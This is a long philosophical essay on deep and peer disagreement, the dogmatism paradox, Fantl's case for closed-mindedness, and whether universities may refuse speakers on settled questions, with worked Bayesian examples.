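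Her distinction matters most when people have to act. A hospital needs a policy on abortion even if its whole ethics committee has suspended judgement about the foetus. The members may then disagree about what to do when they are unsure whether it is a person. Some may say the doubt calls for caution, and others that it leaves the decision to the woman. Feldman accepted that governments have to adopt policies on questions the evidence leaves open. He saw no reason to hide this from students, and thought people make progress when they find that one of their views rests on a principle they cannot support.

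Henderson also reads Fogelin's thesis as a practical one. Fogelin wrote that argument becomes impossible "to the extent" that the context stops being normal, which suggests that the impossibility comes in degrees. If two people share very little, arguing may be hopeless in practice even if some ideal argument would settle the question. On this reading, Fogelin's critics need to show what people with little common ground can do. Henderson lists several suggestions from other philosophers. People might share only the rules of fair discussion, argue from premises that their opponent accepts and they reject, or set the two cases side by side for an audience. But some of these may be persuasion in Fogelin's sense rather than argument.

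Other philosophers doubt that persuasion and reasoning are so separate. In *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement*, Godden and Brenner (2010) agree with Fogelin that the parties to a deep disagreement lack relevant shared commitments. But they discuss cases, mostly from Wittgenstein, in which what they call rational persuasion brings such people together. They conclude that argument is crucial in both deep and normal disagreements, though it plays a different part in each.

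In *On Certainty*, Wittgenstein imagined a king brought up to believe that the world began with him. G. E. Moore could not prove to the king that the earth is much older, but he might convert him by getting him to see the world differently. Wittgenstein added that people are sometimes convinced of a view by its simplicity or symmetry. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, said something similar about chemists who gave up the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston. Their opponents could not prove them wrong, but could point out that the oxygen theory was more accurate and more fruitful.

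Simplicity and accuracy are reasons to accept a theory, unlike threats or stirring music, although people may disagree about how much they count. It is less clear what would play the same role in a moral dispute. A person who spends a year caring for a severely disabled relative may come to see all human life differently. This change could be a discovery or merely an effect of habit and affection, and the person's new opinion does not settle which. A test that separates rational persuasion from other conversions must therefore require more than that someone came to see things differently.

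### Calling a disagreement deep

David Hitchcock, a Canadian philosopher, was in the audience when Fogelin presented his paper in 1983. At the time, Hitchcock thought abortion was wrong because he believed that an unborn child becomes a person with a right to life at some point in its development. In *Deep disagreement as intellectual colonialism*, Hitchcock (2020) recalls that Fogelin's description of people like him, which mentioned immortal souls and revelation, seemed a caricature. Hitchcock believed in human rights and knew the facts about embryos, and he resented hearing that his opinion belonged to another form of life and that nobody could reason him out of it.

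His objection is partly moral, since calling a disagreement deep can be a way of working on an opponent instead of answering them. But he also argues that nobody is ever justified in saying so. He takes this argument from David Adams, a consultant in health care ethics, who considers the husband and parents of a young woman in a persistent vegetative state. They disagree about whether to stop feeding her through a tube. Even if they seem to have nothing left to say to each other, they don't know that their disagreement is deep, because they may still find something more basic that they agree on. Hitchcock thinks the same is true of every dispute, so people can't be sure they have run out of arguments, however long they have argued.

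Hitchcock thinks discussion is possible even with the oracle's followers. He would ask them what they consult it about, whether it has ever misled them, and whether they rely on physics without noticing. If the question were the temperature at which water boils, he would invite them to measure it with a thermometer, after getting the oracle's permission if necessary. He grants that some disputes will persist, but he thinks arguing still helps each side understand the other.

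Hitchcock's own case is a good example of how people wrongly call a disagreement deep. He shows that they should be slow to do so, but not that they must keep arguing. Someone who has searched the house for a lost ring can reasonably stop looking without being sure that it isn't there. The family in the hospital may also have to decide by Friday. A person who stops arguing for such reasons need not claim that argument is impossible, or turn to persuasion without reasons.

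Part of the dispute with Fogelin is about what "deep disagreement" means. Arroyo (2024), in *What are Deep Disagreements?*, finds two definitions in the literature and argues that Fogelin used both without noticing. In what Arroyo calls the logical model, a deep disagreement concerns a belief that no sound reason could support or refute. An example may be Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose, during the Second World War, between staying with his mother and joining the resistance. Sartre thought that no moral theory could tell him which to do. If "deep" means this, deep disagreements have no rational resolution, almost by definition. But anyone who calls a particular disagreement deep has to show that every argument on either side fails. For abortion, that would mean refuting a large literature on what makes something a person.

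In the dialectical model, a deep disagreement is a clash between whole systems of belief. One side may have good reasons that the other side's system gives it no grounds to accept. Some deep disagreements may have a rational resolution and others may not, depending on what the systems contain. Depth comes in degrees, because the systems may overlap more or less.

It is hard to tell how many different standards of evidence people use. Richard Rorty thought that Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine had different ones when they argued about whether the earth moves. Paul Boghossian replied that Bellarmine relied on his eyes like everyone else, but held the surprising theory that the Bible was an authority on the heavens. On Boghossian's account, they simply disagreed about how far to trust a source.

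Melchior (2024) treats "deep disagreement" as a technical term that Fogelin introduced by stipulation, so its definition doesn't have to match anyone's intuitions about which disputes are deep. Philosophers who argue about whether abortion is "really" a deep disagreement may therefore be choosing a definition, when the useful question is whether people can reason their way to agreement about abortion.

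People who cannot agree on whether a foetus is a person may still be able to agree about abortion. Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) grants that the foetus is a person. Thomson asks her readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. He is certainly a person, but most people think that they may disconnect themselves. Arroyo uses her argument to show that people may be able to resolve a dispute even if they cannot resolve one of the questions within it. Critics reply that the case resembles pregnancy after rape more than other pregnancies, but both sides can discuss that objection without mentioning souls. Similarly, someone might defend quotas in a police force by arguing that they make all residents safer, an argument that does not require groups to have moral claims.

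### The equal weight view and the steadfast view

People whose disagreement has outlasted their arguments also have to decide how confident to remain. Philosophers usually begin with a simpler case that David Christensen described in 2007. Two friends in a restaurant each work out their share of the bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. Each knows the other is just as good at arithmetic and has been right just as often. They are epistemic peers, meaning they are about equally well informed and reliable on the question.

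According to the equal weight view, each of them should give the other's opinion the same weight as their own. Adam Elga's *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) makes this more precise. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have given herself a 50% chance of being right if the two of them disagreed, leaving aside the chance that both were wrong. Now that they disagree, she should be no more confident than that.

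Elga argued that the alternative leads to an absurd result. Suppose the friends disagree about a hundred bills, and each time she stays confident in her own answer. She could then conclude, without checking any of the answers, that she had been right in most of these disagreements and was therefore better at arithmetic than he was.

On the steadfast view, a person may sometimes keep their original confidence when a peer disagrees. Thomas Kelly defended this view in 2005 by considering what the evidence supports. Suppose the correct share is $43 and the first friend added up the bill properly, so the bill supports her answer. On the equal weight view, she should still become as unsure as her friend, who made a mistake. Kelly thought this gives too much importance to the friends' opinions and too little to the bill. Hitchcock, who summarises the debate, also reports Harvey Siegel's view that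 a peer's disagreement is one part of a person's total evidence, and that how to respond depends on the details.

This is the same dispute as the one about Aisha and her fuel, except that a friend's answer takes the place of the altitude. Kelly is right that the two friends have not reasoned equally well. But the one who made the mistake also thinks the bill supports him, so both will believe they are following the advice to "trust the evidence if you have reasoned correctly." The equal weight view gives them advice they can use. Checking the bill with a calculator would be even better, but people who disagree about abortion have no comparable way to check who is right.

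### Calculating the effect of a disagreement

Bayes' rule shows what the equal weight view assumes. Suppose that two people answer a yes-or-no question on which the odds are even before either of them speaks. The first gives the right answer with probability *r*₁ and the second with probability *r*₂, whichever answer is right, and their errors are independent. They can disagree only if one is right and the other wrong. The probability that the first person is the one who is right is therefore:

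*r*₁(1 − *r*₂) / [*r*₁(1 − *r*₂) + (1 − *r*₁)*r*₂]

If two people are each right 90% of the time, the chance that a particular one of them is wrong when they disagree is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. The result is the same for any two equally reliable people, although highly reliable people disagree less often.

If the first person is right 90% of the time and the second 60%, the probability that the first is right when they disagree is (0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86. The first person should become slightly less confident than her initial 0.9, and the second should conclude that he is probably wrong.

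When two equally reliable people disagree, their answers cancel out, which leaves the odds where they were before either of them spoke. The probability of "yes" is then 50% only if the odds were even at the start. If other evidence had already made "yes" four times as likely as "no", its probability is still 80%.

Whether their errors are independent also matters. If people who are each right 60% of the time independently contradict the person who is right 90% of the time, it takes six of them to make her more likely wrong than right, with about a 0.44 probability of being right. But if all six got their opinion from the same preacher or newspaper, they may provide little more evidence than one of them would. Since people get many of their moral opinions from their families and communities, the number of people who disagree is a poor guide to how much a moral disagreement should matter.

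People often hold their views with degrees of confidence. Suppose one peer gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2. Giving them equal weight could mean averaging the probabilities, which gives (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55. It could also mean taking the geometric mean of the odds, which are 9 to 1 and 1 to 4. That gives √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, and odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 0.6.

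The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging odds matters more when one person is nearly certain. If the first peer's probability is 0.999 instead of 0.9, the simple average rises only to 0.60, but the geometric mean of the odds gives a probability of 0.94. A fanatic can therefore have a large effect on a group that averages its odds this way.

On the other hand, the geometric mean fits better with Bayes' rule. Suppose both peers receive evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. With the geometric mean, they get 0.86 whether they update first or average first. With the simple average, they get 0.74 if they update first and 0.83 if they average first.

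Neither method is right if the two people have separate evidence. If each began at even odds and then learned something the other did not know, they should multiply their odds. This gives 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, a probability of 0.69. Peers should average if they have read the same arguments; otherwise, they should first tell each other what they know. Under the equal weight view, people should take each other seriously, but the view alone doesn't determine what probability they should settle on.

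### Who counts as a peer

Critics of the equal weight view say that it would leave people without convictions. Intelligent, well-informed people disagree about abortion, taxation and the existence of God, and if they are all peers, then on this view nobody should be confident about any of these things. Matheson (2021), in *Deep Disagreements and Rational Resolution*, shows that if peers should always give each other's opinions equal weight, then deep disagreements between peers have a rational resolution, contrary to Fogelin's thesis. Matheson defends this consequence against philosophers who find it untenable.

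Elga's answer to the critics was that few opponents in such disputes are peers. He imagined two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. Ann has to judge how likely Beth was to get this question right, setting aside what each of them thinks about abortion. They have also discussed whether human beings have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from certain dying infants, and how important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these things, so she expects Beth to be wrong about abortion too. She therefore doesn't regard Beth as a peer and may stay confident. Beth can reason about Ann in the same way.

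Many philosophers think this makes it too easy to dismiss opponents. Suppose Ann thinks she is right about such matters 90% of the time and, judging by Beth's answers to related questions, thinks Beth is right only 20% of the time. By the formula above, learning that Beth disagrees with her about abortion should raise Ann's confidence in her own view from 90% to about 97%. Beth can make the same calculation and become 97% confident of the opposite view. On this reasoning, the more issues two people disagree about, the less either has to consider the other's view. A slaveholder could have dismissed the abolitionists this way, since he thought they were also wrong about property, scripture and race.

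Elga could reply that Ann doesn't assume her own conclusion, because she sets aside her view of abortion. But her views about souls and dying infants probably come from the same commitments as her view of abortion, so they don't give her an independent test of Beth's judgement. The result also depends on which questions Ann chooses. If she counted all their opinions about cruelty, lying and keeping promises, she would find that Beth nearly always agreed with her, and would have to rate Beth highly. If she set aside every opinion on which they differ for the same underlying reason, she might have nothing left to rate Beth by. The equal weight view would then require her neither to defer to Beth nor to ignore her.

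Sarah McGrath, in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), pointed out that moral questions make this problem especially hard. Anyone can judge a weather forecaster by comparing the forecasts with the weather, and people who disagree about the risks of AI can compare some of each other's shorter-term predictions with what happens. But nobody can score Beth's moral opinions without using moral opinions of their own, so neither Ann nor Beth has an independent check that shows her to be the better judge. McGrath argued that a person's belief does not amount to knowledge if they have no more reason to think their opponent is mistaken than to think they are mistaken themselves. She thought this was true of many beliefs about controversial moral questions.

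Her argument doesn't threaten moral beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that it is wrong to torture people for fun, because there are almost no opponents to weigh against the people who hold them. One objection is that morality isn't alone in lacking an independent check, since nobody can test whether their senses are reliable in general without using them. But people disagree about abortion much more than they disagree about what they see and hear.

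Ann can also partly check Beth's moral judgement, and her own, by finding out whether each of them has the relevant facts right, holds consistent opinions, stands to gain from those opinions, and gives the same verdict when someone describes a case in different words. Defenders of slavery did badly on several of these tests. Many profited from it, and they made plainly false claims about the abilities of enslaved people. If Ann and Beth both do well, Ann still believes that Beth is wrong about souls and dying infants, but she has found no reason Beth would accept for trusting Ann's judgement over Beth's.

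## Dismissing an argument whose mistake you cannot find

Suppose Beth gives Ann an argument about abortion. Each premise looks true to Ann and the conclusion seems to follow, but she still thinks the conclusion is false. If she is right, the argument contains a mistake that she can't find. She may feel entitled to ignore the argument because she already knows the answer, but philosophers have found it hard to say what knowing something entitles a person to ignore.

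### The dogmatism paradox

In 1972, the American philosopher Saul Kripke presented an argument in a lecture in Cambridge that anyone who knows something may ignore all the evidence against it. Gilbert Harman published a version of the argument in 1973, and it became known as the dogmatism paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* illustrates it with a parked car. A driver knows that her car is in the car park. If it is there, any evidence that it isn't is misleading, because it points to something false. She can work this out, so she knows that all such evidence is misleading. People should disregard evidence that they know is misleading. So when her reliable colleague Doug reports seeing a truck tow away a car just like hers, she should ignore his report. By the same reasoning, she should ignore a phone call from the towing company and even the empty parking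 space.

Harman answered that new evidence can make a person lose knowledge. Before Doug speaks, the driver knows where her car is, and may also know that any report to the contrary would be misleading. Once he has spoken, she can no longer be sure where her car is, so she no longer knows that his report is misleading, even if her car hasn't moved and Doug saw someone else's.

Most philosophers who study knowledge accepted this answer, but it doesn't explain why the driver shouldn't avoid Doug before he speaks, while she still knows that any bad news from him would be misleading. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) quotes Kripke's later clarification that he had been talking about "a resolution to be made in advance". He imagined someone who wants above all to avoid losing a true belief or gaining a false one. Such a person seems to have good reason to decide now that no future evidence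 will sway them.

Harman's answer also fails to cover weak evidence. Suppose someone knows that a coin is fair, and it then lands heads several times in a row. If the run is too short to destroy her knowledge, she still knows that it is misleading, but it would be dogmatic to give it no weight. Discarding weak evidence can also make a belief look better supported than it is. The philosopher Rachel Fraser gives the example of Robert Millikan, who won a Nobel Prize after measuring the electric charge of tiny droplets and leaving many inconvenient ones out of his report. Someone could defend him by comparing the odd results to stray pieces in a jigsaw box, which people can recognise once the rest of the puzzle fits together, but this defence works only if the other results fit together without them.

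In *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, Salow (2024) argues that the case for avoiding evidence is weaker than it looks. Someone who reads in the *Times* that Arsenal won last night will normally expect the *Guardian* to report the same result, so she has no reason to avoid reading the *Guardian*. If she thinks a book contains a compelling case against one of her beliefs, she should already have doubts about that belief, even if she never opens the book.

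In *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, Simpson (2024) rejects an earlier step in the argument. In his example, Elena knows there is an exam tomorrow because her teacher said so. She also realises that if her trustworthy friend Bobbie told her the school had cancelled it, she couldn't reasonably conclude that Bobbie was wrong. Simpson concludes that she knows about the exam without being able to know that all possible evidence against it is misleading. This seems right for exams and parked cars. It is less clear for the belief that torturing people for fun is wrong, because it is hard to imagine anyone saying something that ought to shake that belief.

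### Fantl's argument for a closed mind

Fantl (2024) accepts the conclusion that Harman wanted to avoid. *Précis of The Limitations of the Open Mind* summarises the 2018 book in which Fantl defended it. For Fantl, people are open-minded about an argument only if they are willing to become less confident in their own view when they have spent time on the argument, find every step compelling and can't find a flaw. Someone could spend a lifetime studying Zeno's arguments against motion and still not be open-minded about them, because they would not persuade him that he was standing still.

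Matheson's review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes its three main premises, which amount to this:

1. In some important and ordinary situations, people know that an argument against their belief is misleading, even if they have studied it, found each step compelling and found no flaw.
2. If people know this in an ordinary situation, they should not engage with the argument open-mindedly.
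3. If people know this, there are important and ordinary situations in which they should not engage with the argument closed-mindedly either.

It follows that people should sometimes refuse to engage with an argument at all, even when they can't say what is wrong with it. Fantl applies this to controversial questions such as global warming, vaccination and the existence of God, as well as to Zeno's puzzles.

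Fantl defends the first premise by arguing that unsurprising events are weak evidence. Clever people can make false conclusions look convincing, and a person who knows little about statistics should expect to be unable to find the mistake in a statistical argument for psychic powers. Their failure to find one is therefore weak evidence that psychic powers exist. The same failure should trouble an expert more, so an amateur can sometimes go on knowing something more easily than an expert can. Fantl also thinks that people sometimes know a thing simply because it seems obvious to them.

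The second premise relies on a step in Harman's statement of the paradox, that people should disregard what they know is misleading. If someone says he is ignoring an argument because it is misleading, we might ask how he knows that, but not why he is ignoring it. Fantl can accept that evidence often destroys knowledge, because he applies this principle only where the knowledge survives.

The third premise concerns people who argue with no intention of changing their own minds. They are likely to insult their opponent and get nowhere if they admit this, and they are being deceptive if they hide it. Fantl's examples include the Listening Project, a conflict resolution organisation whose founder asked a man with racist beliefs friendly, accepting questions. Fantl thought this insincere, because the founder presumably disagreed with the man and didn't tell him the full purpose of the questions.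 He accepts that people should sometimes engage anyway, for instance to correct a simple error or to stand by the victims of prejudice.

### McCormick on honest persuasion

In 2024, the journal *Dialogue* published two commentaries on Fantl's book, with his replies. In *Comments on Jeremy Fantl's The Limitations of the Open Mind*, McCormick (2024) agrees that people seldom have to be open-minded about claims they know are false, but she is more hopeful about talking to those who believe them. She imagines a friend who loses his job, spends months at home on social media and starts to repeat the QAnon conspiracy theory. She would begin by listening and trying to understand what drew him to these ideas, rather than with facts or contempt, and hope that he came to doubt them.

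McCormick compares this to helping someone with an irrational fear. Telling people that a spider is harmless often leaves them just as frightened, and a friend who doesn't say everything she thinks about their fear isn't lying to them. McCormick also thinks it is no more disrespectful to notice that isolation has affected a person's beliefs than to notice that hunger has made him irritable. She admits that she would be holding back an opinion because it might put him off, but she thinks he could share her aim if she described it as helping him regain his autonomy.

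Fantl replies that such conversations are possible but very hard to manage. The friend believes he has discovered something important, and he wants an answer to each point, not counselling. He would also have good reason not to talk seriously to someone who has no interest in learning from him, which is why she hides her attitude. Fantl compares her to an estate agent who doesn't mention that the sellers of a house are Nazis. He grants that a charismatic person could say openly that the theory is going nowhere and still persuade the friend to talk it through, but says he has never managed this himself.

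His third premise is therefore partly a guess about psychology, and experiments could show how often candour puts people off. It also matters whom the speaker hopes to convince. An abolitionist who debated a slaveholder in front of a crowd did not have to pretend to be undecided, because the crowd knew why he was there and could still weigh his reasons.

### Ballantyne on amateurs and obviousness

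Ballantyne (2024), in *Let Me Think About It More*, suggests that people are open-minded about an argument if they are willing to keep thinking about it. They need not commit in advance to accepting it if they can't refute it. Fantl answers with the case of someone asked whether he would rob a bank if the guard were unarmed and the vault open. If he says he would "have to see", he is already willing to rob it. But Ann can still sensibly keep her belief for now and go on looking for the mistake, provided that she would change her mind if the search went badly enough.

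Ballantyne disagrees mainly about what entitles people to dismiss an argument they can't fault. His example is an article by industry-funded scientists who deny that anyone has shown that smoking causes cancer. Most readers couldn't find its mistakes, and he agrees that they can still know that smoking causes cancer. But he thinks this is because they know what the experts say and who paid for the article. A sense that something is obvious is reliable only if experience with the relevant evidence has trained it, and amateurs lack that experience.

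Matheson adds that being an amateur counts against a person's own side too, because people who could easily miss the flaw in an argument against their view of the climate could just as easily have missed one in an argument for it. He also imagines an expert and a novice who know the same thing and then encounter an argument against it that neither can fault. On Fantl's account, the expert may lose her knowledge while the novice keeps his, even though he can see that she has lost hers. Matheson thinks this can't be right.

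Fantl accepts part of this in his replies to Ballantyne. An amateur may lose knowledge if he learns that an expert has tried and failed to find the flaw. But if the amateur has heard only the argument, he can reasonably suppose that an expert would see through it. Fantl also points out that people need no training in moral philosophy to know that certain acts are horribly wrong.

Ballantyne's explanation of the smoking case is hard to extend to acts like torturing a child for fun. People know this is wrong without having checked what the experts think, and they disagree about who the moral experts are. So Fantl seems right that some moral knowledge doesn't depend on expertise. But many slaveholders found it obvious that slavery was acceptable, so finding a moral claim obvious is not enough by itself to know that it's true.

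Ballantyne also objects that people often can't tell whether they know something or only think they do. Fantl replies that advice can be good even if some people misapply it. A dish without peanuts is safe for someone with a peanut allergy, even though a careless cook may be wrong about which dishes contain peanuts. But a careful cook checks the ingredients, and listening to objections is one way to check a belief. Matheson describes the alternative to listening as "get knowledge and then hide".

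Fantl is right that a critic can't fault Ann for ignoring an argument while granting that she knew it was misleading. The critic has to give some reason to think she didn't know.

### How much an unanswered objection should count

Ann can use Bayes' rule to decide how to respond without first settling whether her belief counts as knowledge. She has to estimate how often she would meet an objection she couldn't fault, both if her belief were true and if it were false. The figures below are illustrative.

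Suppose that seemingly flawless objections turn up against 20% of true claims and 80% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is then 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so finding such an objection multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.25. If Ann gives her belief a probability of 0.99, the odds in its favour fall from 99:1 to about 25:1, which lowers the probability only to about 0.96. If she gives it 0.7, the odds fall from 7:3 to 7:12, a probability of about 0.37, and the belief is now more likely false than true.

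Now suppose the objection comes from an advocate so skilled that he can produce one in which Ann finds no mistake against 95% of true claims and 99% of false ones. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. A belief held with 0.99 confidence hardly changes, and one held with 0.7 confidence falls only to 0.69. The advocate's skill makes the objection harder to answer but weaker as evidence. The objection is also weak evidence if Ann knows so little about the subject that almost any argument would look flawless to her, which is Fantl's point about amateurs.

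Ann should be just as wary of clever speakers on her own side. Suppose an advocate can produce a seemingly flawless argument for 99% of true claims and 95% of false ones. Hearing one of these arguments should raise a listener's confidence in the claim from 50% to only about 51%. If Ann reached 70% by listening to this advocate, she was overconfident before Beth said anything.

These numbers also help with the question Harman left open of whether to avoid objections in advance. Suppose Ann is 70% confident, must pick a side, and could find out whether there is a seemingly flawless objection of the ordinary kind. If she doesn't look, she has a 70% chance of being right. If she looks, she has a 38% chance of finding one, in which case she should switch sides. If she finds none, her confidence rises to 90%. Overall, looking raises her chance of being right to 80%. If she starts at 99%, a single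 objection would not make her switch, so her chance of being right is 99% whether or not she looks. If the objection would come from the skilled advocate, she gains nothing by looking at either starting confidence.

The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that gathering evidence is the best policy if it takes almost no time or resources, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Objections take time to study, so a person who is already nearly certain, or who is dealing with someone able to argue for anything, may reasonably decide that studying them isn't worth the time.

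However, enough objections can overturn even a strong conviction. If Ann meets four independent objections of the ordinary kind, her confidence falls from 0.99 to about 0.28. Four versions of the same objection would lower it much less.

Ann's starting confidence also has to be accurate. If only 70% of the moral claims she feels 99% sure of are true, she should start at 0.7, and one ordinary objection should lower her confidence to 0.37. A slaveholder who felt certain could have used the same calculation to dismiss the abolitionists. His arithmetic would have been correct, but feeling certain would not have justified starting at 0.99.

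### Moore's reply

Philosophers defended dismissing arguments in this way long before Fantl. In lectures in 1910 and 1911, G. E. Moore considered principles of David Hume's which implied that Moore could not know that the pencil in front of him existed. Moore replied that he did know it, so at least one of the principles was false. He was surer that the pencil existed than he was of any philosophical principle someone might use against it. Fantl's paper *A Defense of Dogmatism* (2013) argues that people can extend this kind of reply from arguments for scepticism to all controversial matters.

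The reply is logically sound, since a valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise. But someone who is 99% sure that the conclusion is false must also be at least 99% sure that some premise is false. Singer's argument for famine relief has four premises, so someone this sure must give at least one of them about a one in four chance of being false. If the argument had forty premises, a 2.5% chance of each being false could be enough. The reply is therefore easier to make against a long chain of reasoning than against a short one.

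Dismissing an argument this way is also only as reliable as the conviction behind it. In 1792, Mary Wollstonecraft published *A Vindication of the Rights of Woman*. Thomas Taylor answered with a parody, *A Vindication of the Rights of Brutes*, in which he joked that such reasoning would give animals rights too. He expected readers to be more certain that this was absurd than that Wollstonecraft's premises were true. Most people now think she was right about women, and many think animals have rights as well.

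Moore could see his pencil, and so could anyone else in the room. Taylor's readers had nothing comparable to support their certainty about women, and the men among them stood to gain from it. Before giving Moore's reply to a moral argument, people should ask where their certainty comes from and whether they would still have it if they had grown up among the people it disadvantages.

### Aristotle and Anscombe

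Aristotle thought that some questions do not deserve an argument. In the *Topics*, his handbook on debating, he wrote that people who wonder whether they ought to honour the gods and love their parents need punishment, while those who wonder whether snow is white need to look at it.

Someone who doubts that snow is white can settle the question by looking. The philosopher Anaxagoras is said to have argued that snow is black because it is frozen water and water is black, and anyone could check his conclusion by looking at snow. Punishment is not a good answer to doubts about honouring the gods or loving one's parents, because it would silence doubters just as well if they were right. In 399 BC, an Athenian jury sentenced Socrates to death on charges that included failing to recognise the city's gods, but this gave no one a better reason to honour them. Someone whose father beats them may also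 have good reason to ask whether they ought to love him.

A kinder reading is that Aristotle thought moral argument helps only people who already have decent habits. He says something like this in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and it may well be true. But a society with bad habits will then think its critics are the ones who need correcting.

In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that she did not want to argue with someone who thinks in advance that it is an open question whether to rule out having a court execute an innocent man, because "he shows a corrupt mind". But she added that someone who thinks this in an actual crisis may just be an ordinary person facing temptation.

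Her refusal was narrower than it sounds, because she did discuss a hard case. When an audience raised the example of a government that must execute an innocent man or face a hydrogen bomb war, she objected that such examples assume there are only two options, when the government might pretend to comply and arrange the man's escape.

Her paper also shows how the same refusal could go wrong. She listed sodomy, along with killing the innocent, among the acts that the Hebrew-Christian ethic forbids whatever the consequences. English courts still sent men to prison for it. Many people would have thought that only a corrupt person could consider the question open, but most people in Britain have since changed their minds.

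A question is weak evidence of a corrupt mind if conscientious people often ask it too. A student who raises the hydrogen bomb case in a seminar therefore gives little sign of corruption. A minister who asks his officials how to get an innocent man convicted gives a much clearer sign, because conscientious ministers would rarely ask that.

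## Settled questions and the refusal of a platform

When Anscombe declined to argue with someone, she withdrew only from her own conversation, whereas a university that cancels a talk because of the speaker's views also decides what other people will hear. Cancelling a talk for this reason is called no-platforming, a term that dates from the 1970s, when Britain's National Union of Students barred student unions from hosting the National Front, a fascist party. Defenders of a cancellation often say that the question is closed, meaning that its answer is known, and that a university has no more reason to host a debate about it than about whether the Earth is flat.

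### What makes a question closed

Teachers have to decide whether a question is open or closed before they can teach it. They teach one answer as correct if the question is closed, but otherwise set out the competing answers and let pupils make up their own minds. The British philosopher Michael Hand argued in 2008 that a question is open when people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. By this test, which he calls the epistemic criterion, the shape of the Earth is a closed question even if millions of people think it is flat.

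Treating a question as open whenever enough people disagree about it would make openness easier to check, since a survey can count them, but it would also make openness easy to manipulate. A campaign could open any question by recruiting enough followers, and a government could close one by frightening its critics into silence. In a town where nearly everyone approved of slavery, the question of whether slavery is acceptable would be closed in slavery's favour.

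Another test is disciplinary competence. A question is closed if people trained in the relevant field agree on the answer and regard anyone who denies it as incompetent. Most people need some test like this because they can't assess the evidence about vaccines, for example, themselves, but they can find out what immunologists think. However, the test is only as good as the field, so agreement among astrologers doesn't close a question.

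Hand's criterion defines a closed question, while agreement among experts or the public is at best a sign that a question meets that definition. Agreement is a much better sign when the evidence persuaded people than when they agree because dissent is dangerous.

Hand also applied his criterion to morality. He argued that schools should teach that homosexuality is not wrong, rather than present the matter as controversial, because the arguments that it is wrong fail. To settle a moral question this way, someone has to find the mistakes in the opposing arguments. Even then, Fogelin might say that a believer's view of sex belongs to a whole religious system with its own standards for good reasons. Hand's criterion doesn't by itself determine whether such a person is unreasonable or is reasoning well from a mistaken starting point.

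People often disagree about whether a moral question is open as well as about its answer. Diana Hess, an American education researcher, called such questions tipping issues because they move between open and closed. Whether women should vote was an open question in British politics in 1900 and isn't now. Same-sex marriage and abortion have been tipping issues more recently. Two people who both support same-sex marriage may disagree about whether schools should still debate it. The one who wants the debate to stop may think the other is tolerating bigotry, and the one who wants it to continue may think the other is closed-minded.

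### Simpson and Srinivasan's defence of no-platforming

In 2015, more than 3,000 people signed a petition asking Cardiff University to withdraw its invitation to Germaine Greer, a feminist writer who denies that trans women are women. She gave her lecture anyway. Her critics and defenders argued mainly about whether the lecture would endanger trans people. In *No Platforming*, Simpson and Srinivasan (2018) propose a different defence of such campaigns, because they think claims about indirect harm will convince only people who already oppose the speaker. They point out that an economist who argues against welfare programmes may also contribute to harming vulnerable people, yet few campaigners would ban such an economist.

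Their own defence relies on the legal scholar Robert Post's distinction between free speech and academic freedom. Free speech lets everyone, including cranks, take part in the public discussion by which citizens govern themselves. But citizens also need reliable knowledge, and universities produce it by treating ideas unequally. Lecturers fail essays, journals reject papers and departments turn down job applicants, often because of the content of the work. Academic freedom protects the experts who make these judgements from politicians, donors and administrators, but it doesn't give anyone a right to speak at a university.

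On this account, a university may refuse to host a Holocaust denier or an oil company lobbyist who misrepresents climate science. Such speakers ignore the standards of history and climate science, and excluding them doesn't stop any expert from teaching or doing research. But students would violate academic freedom if they blocked the economist who opposes welfare programmes. Even if most of her colleagues think she is wrong, they consider her competent and are entitled to invite her.

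Simpson and Srinivasan regard Greer as a hard case. Scholars with similar credentials disagree about whether trans women are women, and also about whether that question is still open. The question is therefore a tipping issue among experts too, and they have no agreed standard by which Greer is incompetent. Simpson and Srinivasan add that excluding her might be justified if every credentialed expert in the relevant fields came to reject her view.

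Deciding whom to turn away is also hard when whole disciplines disagree, a problem Simpson and Srinivasan leave unsolved. They say that scholars in gender studies treat the permissibility of homosexuality as an axiom, while many philosophers and theologians consider it an open question. Turning away a philosopher who argues that homosexuality is wrong might support the standards of one department and undermine those of another. A rule protecting any speaker whom at least one discipline considers competent might prevent other disciplines from excluding anyone, because philosophers treat almost everything as open.

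They also assume that people can be experts on moral questions, and suggest that someone who has studied the history of slavery is better placed than others to judge whether it is permissible. Such a historian can correct false claims about how slaves lived. But slaveholders also knew a great deal about slavery, and this did not make them good judges of whether it was permissible.

### Sokal's reply

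Alan Sokal, a mathematician at University College London, replied in May 2026 with *Academic Freedom, No-Platforming, and Appeals to "Disciplinary Competence"*. He accepts that universities may turn away incompetent speakers, but objects to the suggestion that a question is settled once all credentialed experts give the same answer.

He compares Western biology departments today, which do not normally invite creationists to give seminars, with Soviet departments in the late 1940s, which did not normally invite geneticists because the state had adopted Trofim Lysenko's rejection of genetics. In both cases, nearly everyone with a post appeared to agree. But today's biologists agree because of two centuries of evidence and open debate, whereas Soviet biologists risked dismissal, prison or execution if they dissented.

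Sokal considers even a well-established scientific result only provisionally settled. Two hundred years after Newton published his laws of motion, physicists had overwhelming evidence for them, yet in 1905 a leading physics journal published a radical revision by Albert Einstein, then an unknown patent clerk. Sokal contrasts this openness to revision with calling something settled to forbid people to question it.

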